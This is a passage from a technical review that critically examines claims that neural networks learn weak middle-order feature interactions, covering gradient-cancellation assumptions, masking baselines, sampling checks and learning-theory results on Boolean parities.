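Researchers can test the explanation on the tabular networks without adjusting n, because with so few variables the true n already gives a curve of moderate depth. If J^(m) follows F^(m), the interaction strength at the highest order should be 1/9 of its value at order 0 with ten variables and 1/11 with twelve. For images, researchers could fix n' in advance from a separate estimate of the feature dimension, or repeat the measurements with coarser and finer grids and check whether the same n' still fits.

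### Whether the gradients cancel

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues check the zero-mean assumption on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They compute the gradients of Δv(i,j,S) with respect to the weights of the first convolutional layer, for ten images, ten pairs per image and 1,000 contexts per pair. They do this for contexts of 0.05n, 0.5n and 0.95n patches, once at the random starting weights and once after 40 epochs. Because each gradient has many components, they report only its projections on the first five principal directions, along which the gradients vary most.

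In all 30 combinations of direction, context size and training stage, the mean is at most about a tenth of the standard deviation. For half-visible images after 40 epochs, for example, the mean along the first direction is 0.0003 and the standard deviation is 0.8675. Deng and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds.

This check averages over pairs as well as contexts, but the theorem needs the gradients to cancel across the contexts of each pair. Suppose each pair has its own gradient, the same in every context, and these gradients average to zero over the pairs. The overall mean is then zero and the variance is the same at every order, but averaging over contexts cancels nothing. F^(m) is proportional to w^(m), so it falls linearly with m. Zero mean and equal variance therefore do not produce a U without independence. The 2025 statement of the theorem lists only the zero mean as an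 assumption, and the 2021 paper asserts independence in the proof without testing it.

The reported means give some evidence against independence. Each is an average of 100,000 gradients. If the gradients were independent with a true mean of zero, this average would typically be about 0.3 per cent of the standard deviation. After 40 epochs, the largest means are about 10 per cent of the standard deviation for the smallest contexts, 2 per cent for half-visible images and 8 per cent for the largest contexts. Means this far from zero are very unlikely to occur by chance, so either the true mean is not zero or the gradients are correlated.

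Gradients from different contexts are likely to be correlated, because the masked images overlap. Two random contexts of 127 patches share about 64 patches, and some contexts differ by a single swapped patch. A network that responds similarly to similar images will also have similar gradients for them.

Even a very weak correlation changes the result. If the gradients from different contexts have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

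σ² · [ρ + (1−ρ)/C(n−2,m)].

The second term vanishes as the number of contexts grows, but the first does not. With 256 patches and ρ = 0.01, F^(m) at the middle order is about 0.05 of its value at order 0, far above 10^−38. At the highest order there is only one context, so correlation has no effect and F^(m) stays at 0.0039. F^(m) is then larger at the middle order than at the highest, and the predicted U shape disappears. This happens whenever the average correlation at the middle order exceeds about 0.00006. A correlation of around 0.01 within each pair could produce means as large as those reported for half-visible images, although this is a rough guess based on five projections in one layer.

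One could settle this by averaging the same gradients over the 1,000 contexts for each image and pair, then comparing the size of the average with the size of a single gradient. Under the theorem's assumptions, the ratio should be about 3 per cent at every context size. A higher ratio would mean that the gradients cancel less than the formula requires.

### The growing spread of the gradients

The measurements contradict the assumption of equal variance more directly. These are the standard deviations along the first principal direction:

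| Stage | Contexts of 0.05n | Contexts of 0.5n | Contexts of 0.95n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| After 40 epochs | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.55 |

The spread grows with context size, by a factor of 2.3 before training and 3.8 after 40 epochs. The other four directions show the same trend.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge the difference but call it negligible, because F^(m) varies far more between orders than the spread does. This is true for n = 256, where F^(m) varies by a factor of 10^38 and the spread by a factor of four. But they fit the measured curves with a much smaller n', for which F^(m) varies far less. With n' = 10, for example, F^(m) rises by a factor of 1.7 from m = 4 to m = 8, while the measured spread grows by a factor of 1.8 from half-visible to almost complete images.

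Correcting for the unequal spread would therefore change the fitted curve considerably. If the values at 0.05n, 0.5n and 0.95n are used for orders 0, 4 and 8, the curve for ten variables is still U-shaped, but its middle rises from 0.07 to 0.14 and its right-hand end from 0.11 to 0.43. If the uncorrected curve matches the data closely, the corrected curve for the same n' cannot, so the choice of n' may conceal the error in the assumption.

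### From one step to a trained network

Theorem 1 concerns the size of the parts of a single training step, whereas the interaction strength J^(m) measures the size of the interactions after thousands of steps. Connecting the two requires knowing how a step changes an interaction. To a first approximation, the change in I^(m)(i,j) depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the whole step, because all the parts act on the same weights. The other parts can therefore change an interaction a great deal even when its own part is tiny.

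Even the effect of an interaction's own part is not proportional to F^(m). The gradient is a factor in both the step and the response to it, so under the same assumptions the effect is proportional to w^(m)/C(n−2,m), without the square root. With ten variables, the effect at m = 4 is 0.008 of its order-0 value, while F^(m) is 0.066 of its order-0 value. F^(m) also includes the weight w^(m), which J^(m) leaves out. Without the weight, the formula would give a symmetrical curve with both ends at the same height.

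The result also depends on how one splits the step. The output is a sum of Harsanyi dividends as well as a sum of pair interactions, so one can split the same step by subset order. Suppose the gradients of the scores v(S) on different masked inputs are independent, with zero mean and equal variance. The assumptions of Theorem 1 then hold. But the dividend of a set of s variables is a signed sum of 2^s scores, so the typical size of its gradient grows as 2^(s/2). A ten-variable dividend would receive a part 16 times as large as that of a two-variable dividend. The same step would seem weakest at middle context orders when split by pair interactions, but largest for the largest conjunctions when split by dividends. The parts for the dividends mostly cancel when added, so their sizes do not measure what the network learns.

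Over many steps, a small part of the step with a consistent direction can move the weights farther than a larger part with a random one. Suppose one part of each step has size 1 and a random direction, while another has size 0.06 and always the same direction. After 10,000 steps, the first has moved the weights by about 100 and the second by 600. Theorem 1 gives the typical size of a part at one moment but does not establish whether its direction persists.

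The averaging in the proof does not depend on learning. If the pair effects Δv(i,j,S) themselves are independent across contexts with zero mean, their average shrinks at middle orders just as the average gradient does. Random set functions therefore show much the same curve without any training, so a U-shaped spectrum that resembles F^(m) is weak evidence that gradient descent produced it.

Finally, F^(m) depends only on n and m, so it is the same for every task. The threshold function of ten variables has all its interaction strength at context orders 3 and 4. A network that reproduced this function on every masked input would have the same spectrum, however small F^(m) is at those orders. The argument therefore applies at most to how quickly a network learns interactions of a given order, not to what it can represent. A theory of what is hard to learn has to take the target function into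 account, as the known hardness results for parities do.

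## How far the measured curves can be trusted

Averaging over contexts gives even pure noise a U-shaped order spectrum. Suppose the score v(S) on every masked input is an independent random number, always with the same mean and spread. The typical size of I^(m)(i,j) is then proportional to 1/√C(n−2,m), which gives these values for ten variables:

| Context order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
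|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to order 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1 |
| J^(m) | 2.59 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 2.59 |

The middle order is about an eighth as strong as the two ends, without any learning.

This matters most for the tabular networks, which have 10 and 12 variables. Noise would produce a dip in their spectra, with the middle falling to 0.06 of the ends for 12 variables, so the right-hand end is more informative than the dip. Noise makes both ends equally high, whereas the gradient formula of Deng and colleagues puts the right-hand end at a ninth of the left-hand end for ten variables. A spectrum that fits neither ratio would need another explanation.

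### Smooth curves from similar masks

Independent noise does not explain the image curves. With 256 patches, Deng and colleagues average over 100 sampled contexts at each size, which would shrink the noise by a factor of 10 at every size except the two extremes, which have only one context each. Noise would therefore produce a spike at each end and a flat floor between them, but the measured curves are high throughout the lowest and highest tenths of the range.

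But scores on different masks are not independent, because masked images that share most of their patches usually get similar scores. Suppose v(S) is still random, but the correlation between two scores is 0.98^d, where d is the number of patches on which the two masks differ. The pair effects in two contexts that differ in d patches then also have correlation 0.98^d. With 100 sampled contexts, the typical size of I^(m)(i,j) relative to order 0 is as follows, and the other half of the curve mirrors these values.

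| Patches in the context | 0 | 13 | 26 | 51 | 77 | 102 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Similar scores for similar masks | 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The curve is a smooth U. The pair effects have a correlation of about 0.6 in contexts of 13 patches, where they mostly reinforce each other. The correlation falls to 0.08 in contexts of 128 patches, where the effects mostly cancel out.

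The value 0.98 is arbitrary and sets the depth of the dip, much as n' does in the gradient formula, so a good fit to the measured curves would prove little. Still, to produce a smooth U, a network only has to respond similarly to similar masked images, and networks with random weights usually do.

### Separating averaging from learning

The simplest control is to average |Δv| over contexts, whereas J^(m) takes the absolute value after averaging. This version is flat for both random functions above. If a trained network's curve is still U-shaped under this version, its pair effects are smaller in half-visible images. If the curve becomes flat, the middle-order effects are as strong as the others but cancel across contexts. This control needs no new runs of the network, because the existing procedure already computes every Δv.

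Researchers could also shuffle the scores for the tabular networks, since ten variables give only 1,024 masked inputs. Randomly exchanging scores among masks of the same size keeps the average score at each size but removes any link to particular variables. If the shuffled spectrum matches the real one, the U shape provides no evidence of which variables interact.

Neither control isolates the effect of training. Doing so requires measuring the same architecture both untrained and after training on randomly assigned labels. A large network can memorise such labels even though they have no relation to the content of the images. If the U appeared only after training but was just as deep with random labels, it would depend on training but not on meaningful categories.

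Deng and colleagues report none of these controls in the main text of either paper. They do have evidence that the measure does not produce a U for every network, since networks trained with an added loss term that favours middle orders have a peak there. So the spectrum responds to what a network learns, but this does not show what causes the U in ordinarily trained networks.

In the closest published control, Ren, Zhou and colleagues gave networks white-noise images and found far fewer salient dividends than for normal images (*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, 2021). Large dividends therefore depend on the input's content and do not come from masking alone.

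### What replaces a hidden patch

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a pixel can't be left out the way a player can be left out of a game. The same paper compares five ways of filling in hidden pixels. A blurred baseline replaces each hidden pixel with a smoothed version of itself. A conditional baseline averages the network's output over plausible values of the hidden variables, given the visible ones. The learned baseline is the paper's own proposal. Ren and colleagues score each method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using a ratio based on the dividends that remain after masking and any new ones that masking creates. A lower ratio is better.

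| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline has an advantage here, because the paper defines the best baseline by much the same criterion. The mean baseline comes last on CIFAR-10, which is more important because Deng and colleagues use it for their own CIFAR-10 spectra. Ren and colleagues explain that mean values scatter grey dots over an image, and that these dots can form new edges that the network responds to.

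A wrong baseline also changes the apparent size of an interaction. The paper's example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), with inputs x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, hiding either variable makes its factor zero, so the only dividend is w for the pair. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same function has four dividends: 2w for the empty set, −4w and −3w for the single variables, and 6w for the pair, which is six times too large. For products of this kind, Ren and colleagues prove that m' wrong baselines can split one conjunction into as many as 2^m' patterns, most of them smaller than the original.

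Incomplete masking can shift interaction strength along the order spectrum. For example, a conjunction of five variables can be written as a product of five factors, each equal to 1 when its variable is visible. If hiding a variable sets its factor to 0, a pair has no effect in an empty context and an effect of 1 when the other three variables are visible. If hiding a variable only halves its factor, the pair's effect is 1/32 in the empty context and 1/4 in the full one. The effect at the lowest order has then risen from zero to an eighth of the effect at the highest order.

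The masked images are also strangest at the low orders. At context order 0, the four images show at most two patches on an even background, and the training data probably included nothing like them. The network may respond strongly to these images, but it is unclear what this implies about ordinary photographs. However, Ren and colleagues caution that a baseline can look unnatural to people without creating abnormal features in a network.

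Mean and conditional baselines are both legitimate, but they measure different quantities. With the mean baseline, the interaction includes the disturbance from a grey square. A conditional baseline would remove that disturbance and keep the images closer to the training data. When nearly the whole photograph is visible, the surroundings largely determine a missing patch, so filling it in plausibly would often change the score very little, and the right-hand end of the U would probably be lower.

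### The scale of the score

The log odds of the correct class grow without bound as its probability p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log odds, while an equal rise from 0.5 to 0.509 adds only 0.036. Deng and colleagues select images that the network classifies correctly, so p is often close to 1 when nearly all the patches are visible. Small differences in probability can then produce large pair effects at the highest orders.

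Using the probability p itself would not remove the problem. Suppose the log odds are 2 in some context and each of two patches adds 2, so the patches do not interact on the log-odds scale. The probability rises from 0.881 to 0.982 with one patch and to 0.998 with both, a pair effect of −0.086. This interaction comes entirely from the ceiling at 1. A U-shaped curve that appeared on both scales would be more convincing than one that appeared on only one.

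A study of the board game Go shows how masking and the score's scale can together produce high-order interactions. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) computed dividends for KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They used the log odds of a win for white as the score and ten stones, five of each colour, as the variables. Most of the salient interactions had a high subset order.

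Zhou and colleagues trace this to the boards that the masking creates. Real games nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones, so the network learned mostly from balanced positions. Removing stones at random often leaves one colour so far ahead that the score saturates, and a saturated score needs corrections at many subset sizes, much as an OR does. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat many of the high-order interactions as a problem to correct before looking for patterns that players could use. Random masking also takes photographs out of the training distribution, so the strong interactions at the ends of the image spectra should be checked for the same problem.

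### Pairs, patches and images

Sampling only nearby patches adds a spurious interaction. If one of two adjacent patches is visible and the other is grey, the boundary between them is an artificial edge, which is absent when both are visible or both are hidden. Suppose this edge lowers the score by e and the patches otherwise contribute independently. Then Δv = 0 + e + e + 0 = 2e, although the network combines nothing from the two patches. If e is the same in every context, it raises all orders equally and makes the dip look shallower. If the edge matters more against an almost blank background, it raises the low-order end of the curve.

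Patch size determines what can count as an interaction, because everything that happens inside one patch belongs to that patch's single effect. On ImageNet, a patch is 14 pixels wide, so an edge or a small texture can fit inside it and be missing from the spectrum. With smaller patches, the same edge would span several patches and contribute to pair interactions. Deng and colleagues describe only one grid for images, and it remains an open question whether middle orders are also weak on a finer or coarser one.

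Dividing by the average over all orders can make a change at the ends look like a change in the middle. If only the two end values of a flat spectrum with 13 context sizes increase fivefold, J^(m) at the other 11 sizes falls from 1 to 0.62, although the interactions there have not changed. Spectra without this division would show whether training weakens the middle or only strengthens the ends.

### How much each order contributes

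J^(m) also leaves out the weight that each order has in the exact decomposition of v(N). This weight falls by a factor of n−1 from the lowest order to the highest. With 256 patches, the orders above 0.9n account for 0.9 per cent of the total weight, and those between 0.4n and 0.6n account for 20 per cent. Interactions above 0.9n would therefore have to be about 22 times as strong as those in the middle range to contribute as much, assuming that positive and negative interactions cancel to the same degree in both ranges.

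However, these weights depend on where the decomposition begins. It starts from a blank image and measures the effect of adding each patch alone. An equally exact decomposition starts from the complete image, measures the effect of removing each patch alone, and then adds the pair interactions. Its weights are reversed, so the highest order counts n−1 times as much as order 0. Since both decompositions are valid, it is reasonable that J^(m) gives neither end more weight, but this also means that no single spectrum can show how much of a prediction depends on each order.

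### What the stability checks cover

Deng and colleagues tested whether their samples were large enough, using an AlexNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured instability by repeating each estimate and dividing the average difference between repeats by the average estimate. When they kept 100 pairs fixed and drew new contexts, instability fell below 0.05 at about 100 contexts. When they drew new pairs and used 100 contexts for each, it fell below 0.1 at about 200 pairs.

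The check on pairs is weak, because pure sampling noise would pass it. If every true I^(m)(i,j) were zero, the estimates would be only noise, but the average of 200 absolute values would still differ by only roughly 6 per cent between repeats. The check on contexts is stricter. With 100 fixed pairs, pure noise would produce differences of about 8 or 9 per cent at every size except the two extremes, so the average over all 13 sizes would be near 7 per cent and fail the check. The reported value below 5 per cent is therefore good evidence that the curve as a whole is not sampling noise.

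Deng and colleagues average the instability over all orders, so their figure is not evidence about any single order. The estimates for six middle orders could be pure noise and add only about 4 percentage points to that average. Sampling too few contexts would not create the dip at the middle orders, though, because leftover noise makes a weak interaction look stronger than it is. Larger samples would therefore make the dip deeper.

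The checks vary only the random choice of contexts and pairs. The images, the baseline, the patch size and the distance between paired patches stay the same in every repeat.

### Errors in dividends

Dividends involve no averaging, so small irregularities in the scores accumulate in them. Ren and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on sparse interactions that, if each score has an independent error, the error in a dividend of s variables has 2^s times the variance of the error in a single score. Its typical size is therefore 2^(s/2) times as large, which is a factor of 2 for a pair, 5.7 for five variables and 32 for ten.

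Independent errors therefore distort the two kinds of order in opposite directions. They make large conjunctions look strong, but they cancel out at middle context orders. The same errors could make an irregular network appear to have strong high-order interactions when measured by subset order and weak middle-order interactions when measured by context order.

The independent errors in the scores of the language models in that paper must be smaller than 1 per cent of the largest dividend. Suppose that the largest of the 1,023 dividends of ten words is 1, all the other true dividends are zero, and each score has an independent error of 0.01. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the largest dividend, noise alone would then produce about 380 salient dividends. Ren and colleagues found only about 30 to 50 on average.

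The number of salient dividends also depends on the threshold. Ren and colleagues use 5 per cent of the largest dividend for language models and 10 per cent for a tabular network, and Zhou and colleagues use 15 per cent for KataGo. Counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### What the sparsity theorem assumes

In the same 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues prove that a network has only a limited number of salient dividends if it meets three conditions:

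- Every dividend of more than M variables is zero.
- On average, the score rises as more variables become visible.
- The average score does not fall too steeply under masking. When the number of visible variables drops from m to m', at least a fraction (m'/m)^p of the score remains, where p is a constant.

The theorem's first condition excludes large conjunctions in advance, so the theorem is not evidence that networks avoid them. In the experiments, however, Ren and colleagues set M = 9 for inputs of ten variables, so the condition excludes only the dividend of all ten.

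Between 85 and 90 per cent of the sentences given to the language models met the second condition. The rest still had fairly few salient dividends, about 43 to 80 on average, compared with 29 to 51 for those that met the condition. Sparsity is therefore more common than the theorem can explain. For the third condition, p was around 0.9 to 1.5.

The resulting limits are loose. For the three language models, they averaged 184 to 293 salient dividends out of 1,024, about six times the actual numbers. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative dividends of the same size cancel. The theorem bounds their sum, which can be small even when there are many large dividends, if they cancel almost completely.

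### Separating AND from OR

An OR of ten variables produces 1,023 dividends. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues split every score into two parts, explaining one by AND interactions and the other by OR interactions. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one variable in its set is present, so the OR of ten variables becomes a single interaction of order 10.

The network does not determine how each score is divided between the AND and OR parts. For each masked input, the method assigns half the score plus a fitted number to the AND part, and half the score minus that number to the OR part. It chooses these numbers to minimise the total absolute size of all the interactions. Ten variables give 1,024 scores, each with its own fitted number. Zhou and colleagues also fit a small correction to each score to absorb noise, adding another 1,024 fitted numbers.

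Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, extracted interactions twice from the same BERT language model and sentence, changing only the starting values of the fit. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by 21 per cent. The full set of interactions from each run exactly reproduces the network's scores on all the masked inputs, so agreement with the network's output cannot show which set is right.

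The overlap counts identical sets of words, so two extractions could share few sets and still have similar numbers of interactions at each subset order. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small input noise led to completely different high-order interactions. Anyone who uses this method to measure spectra by subset order therefore needs to repeat the fits and report the variation separately for each order.

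Chen and colleagues propose keeping only the interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. This should remove many interactions that arise by chance in a single fit or a single network. But if the networks are all tested on inputs with the same grey patches or removed words, they may also respond to those changes in the same way, and the method would then keep those responses as shared knowledge.

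## Which degrees of Boolean function gradient descent learns

Learning theorists study a related question about Boolean functions, whose inputs each take one of two values. They classify interactions by degree, the number of variables multiplied together in one term of the function's Fourier expansion. For functions with a single term, their results support much of the proposed pattern, since gradient descent learns low degrees and fails on middle ones. But it learns the highest degrees only from unusual starting weights, so the theory predicts that ordinary networks learn less well as the degree rises and do not recover at the highest degrees.

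### Degree, subset order and context order

Let each input x_i be +1 or −1. Every function of n such inputs is a sum of products,

f(x) = Σ_T F(T) · Π_(i∈T) x_i,

with one term for each subset T of the variables. The numbers F(T) are the Fourier coefficients, and the degree of a term is |T|. The product is the parity of T, which is +1 if an even number of the variables in T are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. For masked inputs, let x_i be −1 if variable i is visible and +1 if it is at its baseline. Then

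F(T) = the average of (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S) over all 2^n sets S.

A Harsanyi dividend uses only masks that hide everything outside its subset, whereas a Fourier coefficient uses all masks, which on average show half of the other variables. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in large language models, give the conversion between the two:

U(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_(T⊇S) F(T).

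A Fourier term of degree 10 contributes to dividends of every subset order up to 10. Conversely, the AND of ten variables has a single dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, which are spread over degrees 0 to 10 and all have size 1/1,024. Of these, 252 have degree 5 and only one has degree 10. The coefficients of OR have the same size, apart from the constant term, although AND and OR are at opposite extremes of context order.

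For context order, only the terms that contain both variables of a pair matter:

Δv(i,j,S) = 4 · Σ_(T∋i,j) (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T).

Each term changes sign whenever one of its other variables is added to the context, so its contributions largely cancel over contexts of middle size. The next table gives the size of I^(m)(i,j), relative to order 0, for a function of ten variables with a single term that contains the pair. Orders 5 to 8 have the same sizes as orders 3 to 0, respectively.

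| Degree of the term | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any single term of degree 3 to 9 gives strong interactions at the lowest and highest context orders and weak ones in the middle. If a function has many terms whose coefficients have independent random signs, the typical size of I^(m)(i,j) is also largest at the lowest and highest orders, whatever the terms' degrees. A U-shaped spectrum by context order is therefore not evidence that a network has learned low and high degrees but not the ones in between.

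### Why parities of many variables are hard

Parities isolate the effect of degree, because each is a single Fourier term. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to learn the parity of a randomly chosen subset of its d inputs. The network had one hidden layer with 10d neurons, enough to represent any such parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 inputs it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

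Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. With a squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivatives of the network's output. Over uniformly random inputs, different parities have zero correlation with each other, so no fixed function can correlate strongly with many of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/|H|, where H is the set of possible targets and G² bounds the mean squared size of the derivatives. There are 2^d parities of d inputs. For d = 30, that is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about 1/33,000 of G. The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger or deeper network does not remove the problem.

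If the learner knows that the parity has exactly k variables, |H| is only C(d,k). With 30 inputs, there are 435 parities of two variables, 27,405 of four and about 155 million of fifteen. The count then falls to 435 for 28 variables and one for all 30. The bound on the typical signal, G/√C(d,k), is therefore U-shaped in the degree and has almost the same binomial factor as Theorem 1 of Deng and colleagues.

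This is the closest that independent theory comes to showing that the lowest and highest orders are easy to learn and the middle orders hard. But the difficulty here comes from having to find one subset among many, whereas Deng and colleagues average one interaction over many contexts. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it allows a strong signal for the full parity but does not guarantee one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity fixed in advance is not hard in their sense, and that a suitable recurrent network can compute the full parity.

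Gradient descent succeeds in practice at low degrees. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four variables among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. For every combination of batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, at least one learning rate solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of variables in the parity. This is close to the best possible, since any gradient method with a constant level of noise needs at least n^Ω(k) computational steps.

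Accuracy in these runs usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different from the start for weights attached to the relevant inputs, and that training amplifies this difference long before accuracy improves. They also found no early successes in a million trials, which is evidence against a random search because one would have produced many.

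These hardness results assume noisy or imprecise gradients. Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds any parity in polynomial time, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can too, if it uses small batches and carefully constructed starting weights. The results also assume uniformly random inputs, and photographs and sentences are far from uniformly random. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently under more favourable input distributions.

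### Lower-degree terms as steps to higher ones

Most functions of interest have many terms, and a network can use a low-degree term to find variables that a higher-degree term also contains. One example is the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The network can find x₁ from the first term, because x₁ alone correlates with the output. It then needs to find only one new variable, x₂, to learn the second term, and one more, x₃, to learn the third. If the function is only x₁x₂x₃, no single variable or pair of variables correlates with the output, so the network has to find all three at once.

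Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with the leap of a function. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, while x₁x₂x₃ alone and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ both have leap 3. They conjecture that the training time for a function that depends on only a few of d inputs grows as d^max(Leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks and a class of functions with Gaussian inputs, under further technical assumptions about the training. In that setting, the network learns the relevant variables in successive stages, with pauses between them.

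With 100 inputs, the conjecture gives a training time on the order of 10,000 for the staircase and a million for x₁x₂x₃ alone, although both have degree 3. A staircase with ten steps would still have leap 1. A network may therefore learn a high-degree interaction easily if the target function also contains the lower-degree terms that build up to it, and degree determines difficulty only when those terms are missing. This argument does not produce a U-shaped curve either, because difficulty always increases with leap size.

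*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of such steps in language models. It examined the strongest Fourier coefficients of a sentiment classifier and of a model that matches images with captions, using 20 inputs for each. Removing one variable from a strong interaction left another of the strongest interactions more than 80 per cent of the time. Nearly all strong interactions could be built up one variable at a time, in some order, passing only through other strong interactions.

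This structure does not prove that the models learned their interactions step by step. A conjunction of five variables has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the variables, so it passes both tests perfectly no matter how the network learned it. Testing the staircase account would require measuring the coefficients at several points during training.

### Parities over almost all variables

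Whether gradient descent easily learns the highest degrees depends on whether it can learn parities that contain all the inputs, or all but a fixed number of them. The number of candidate subsets is not an obstacle, since with 50 inputs only one parity contains all 50 and 1,225 contain 48. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that whether gradient descent learns these parities depends on the distribution of the starting weights.

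The favourable case is the Rademacher initialization, in which every hidden-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. A hidden neuron sums the products w_i x_i, each of which is also +1 or −1. If N of the d products are −1, the sum is d − 2N. With four inputs, the possible sums are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and N alternates between even and odd from one sum to the next. The sum therefore determines the parity of the inputs, up to a sign that depends only on the weights.

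A ReLU neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The bend at zero gives the output a small correlation with the parity of the inputs. This correlation, measured as the average of the output times the parity, is about 0.06 in size with 50 inputs and 0.03 with 200. Because it falls only as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, a network can combine many such neurons to compute the parity accurately.

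Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with Rademacher weights and enough hidden neurons computes the full parity of d inputs perfectly after one step of gradient descent on its output weights, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d). On the order of d⁴ neurons are enough if they are ReLUs, and on the order of d² if their output has an upper limit. For a parity that omits a of the inputs, their bound grows to d^(4+2⌈a/2⌉), which is d⁶ for a = 2 and d⁸ for a = 4. Smaller networks may also succeed, but the increase fits the idea that parities get harder to learn away from the top degree.

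Gaussian starting weights remove the advantage. Flipping different inputs then changes the neuron's sum by different amounts, so the sum no longer shows whether the number of flips is even or odd. To turn this into a proof, Abbe and colleagues define the gradient alignment of a target. It is the average squared distance between the gradient for that target and the gradient for labels chosen by coin toss. If the alignment stays below ε, a network trained for T steps, with noise of size τ added to each gradient, has an accuracy of at most

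1/2 + T√ε/(2τ).

This is because training on the parity then follows almost the same path as training on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights, the alignment is exponentially small for every parity over at least half of the inputs. Such a network needs exponentially many neurons or steps, or exponentially small noise, to beat guessing. The proof covers the correlation loss, −yŷ, where y is the label and ŷ is the network's output, but not the losses normally used in practice.

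To study initializations between the two cases, Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to weights of +1 and −1. They prove that the network still learns the full parity if σ is at most of the order of 1/d and fails if σ exceeds some constant. Whether it learns the parity for σ between these bounds is an open question.

Their experiments use a more realistic set-up, with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons, and train all layers at once with the hinge loss. With 50 inputs, accuracy on the full parity fell as σ increased, but the networks still learned to some extent at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. With 100, 150 and 200 inputs, they learned nothing at these values. Training also failed with two other discrete choices of starting weights, one with some weights at zero and one with weights from the set −2, −1, 1, 2. The argument about sums explains both failures. A neuron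 with a zero weight does not respond to that input, so its output has no correlation with the full parity. With weights of two sizes, the sum no longer alternates between even and odd N.

By contrast, the same network did about equally well on parities of three and five variables whether its starting weights were Rademacher, perturbed or Gaussian. The choice of starting weights therefore matters little for low-degree parities, but success on high-degree ones depends on those weights happening to suit the target.

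| Variables in the parity | Starting weights of +1 or −1 | Gaussian starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number k | Learned, with about d^(k−1) examples | Learned, with about d^(k−1) examples |
| About half of d | Not learned with large batches and limited precision | Not learned with large batches and limited precision |
| All but a fixed number | Learned | Not learned by two-layer networks with the correlation loss |

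Only in the middle column are low and high degrees easy to learn and middle degrees hard. Practitioners usually draw starting weights from a Gaussian or another continuous distribution, so the right-hand column is the better guide to the networks that Deng and colleagues measured. In that column, difficulty does not fall at high degrees. Even where the full parity is easy to learn, it would not explain strong interactions at high context orders, because its interaction strength is the same at every context order.

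### The bias towards low degree

Other theoretical work also predicts a decline with degree. The average sensitivity of a function with outputs +1 and −1 is the average number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped. It equals Σ_T |T| · F(T)², so a function with low sensitivity must have most of its weight at low degrees. Butler and colleagues cite two papers as establishing a low degree for transformers, including a 2024 paper by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin on why transformers have difficulty with sensitive functions. Kang and colleagues cite earlier spectral analyses of neural networks in support of the same conclusion. Barak and colleagues mention the related finding that networks fit slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones.

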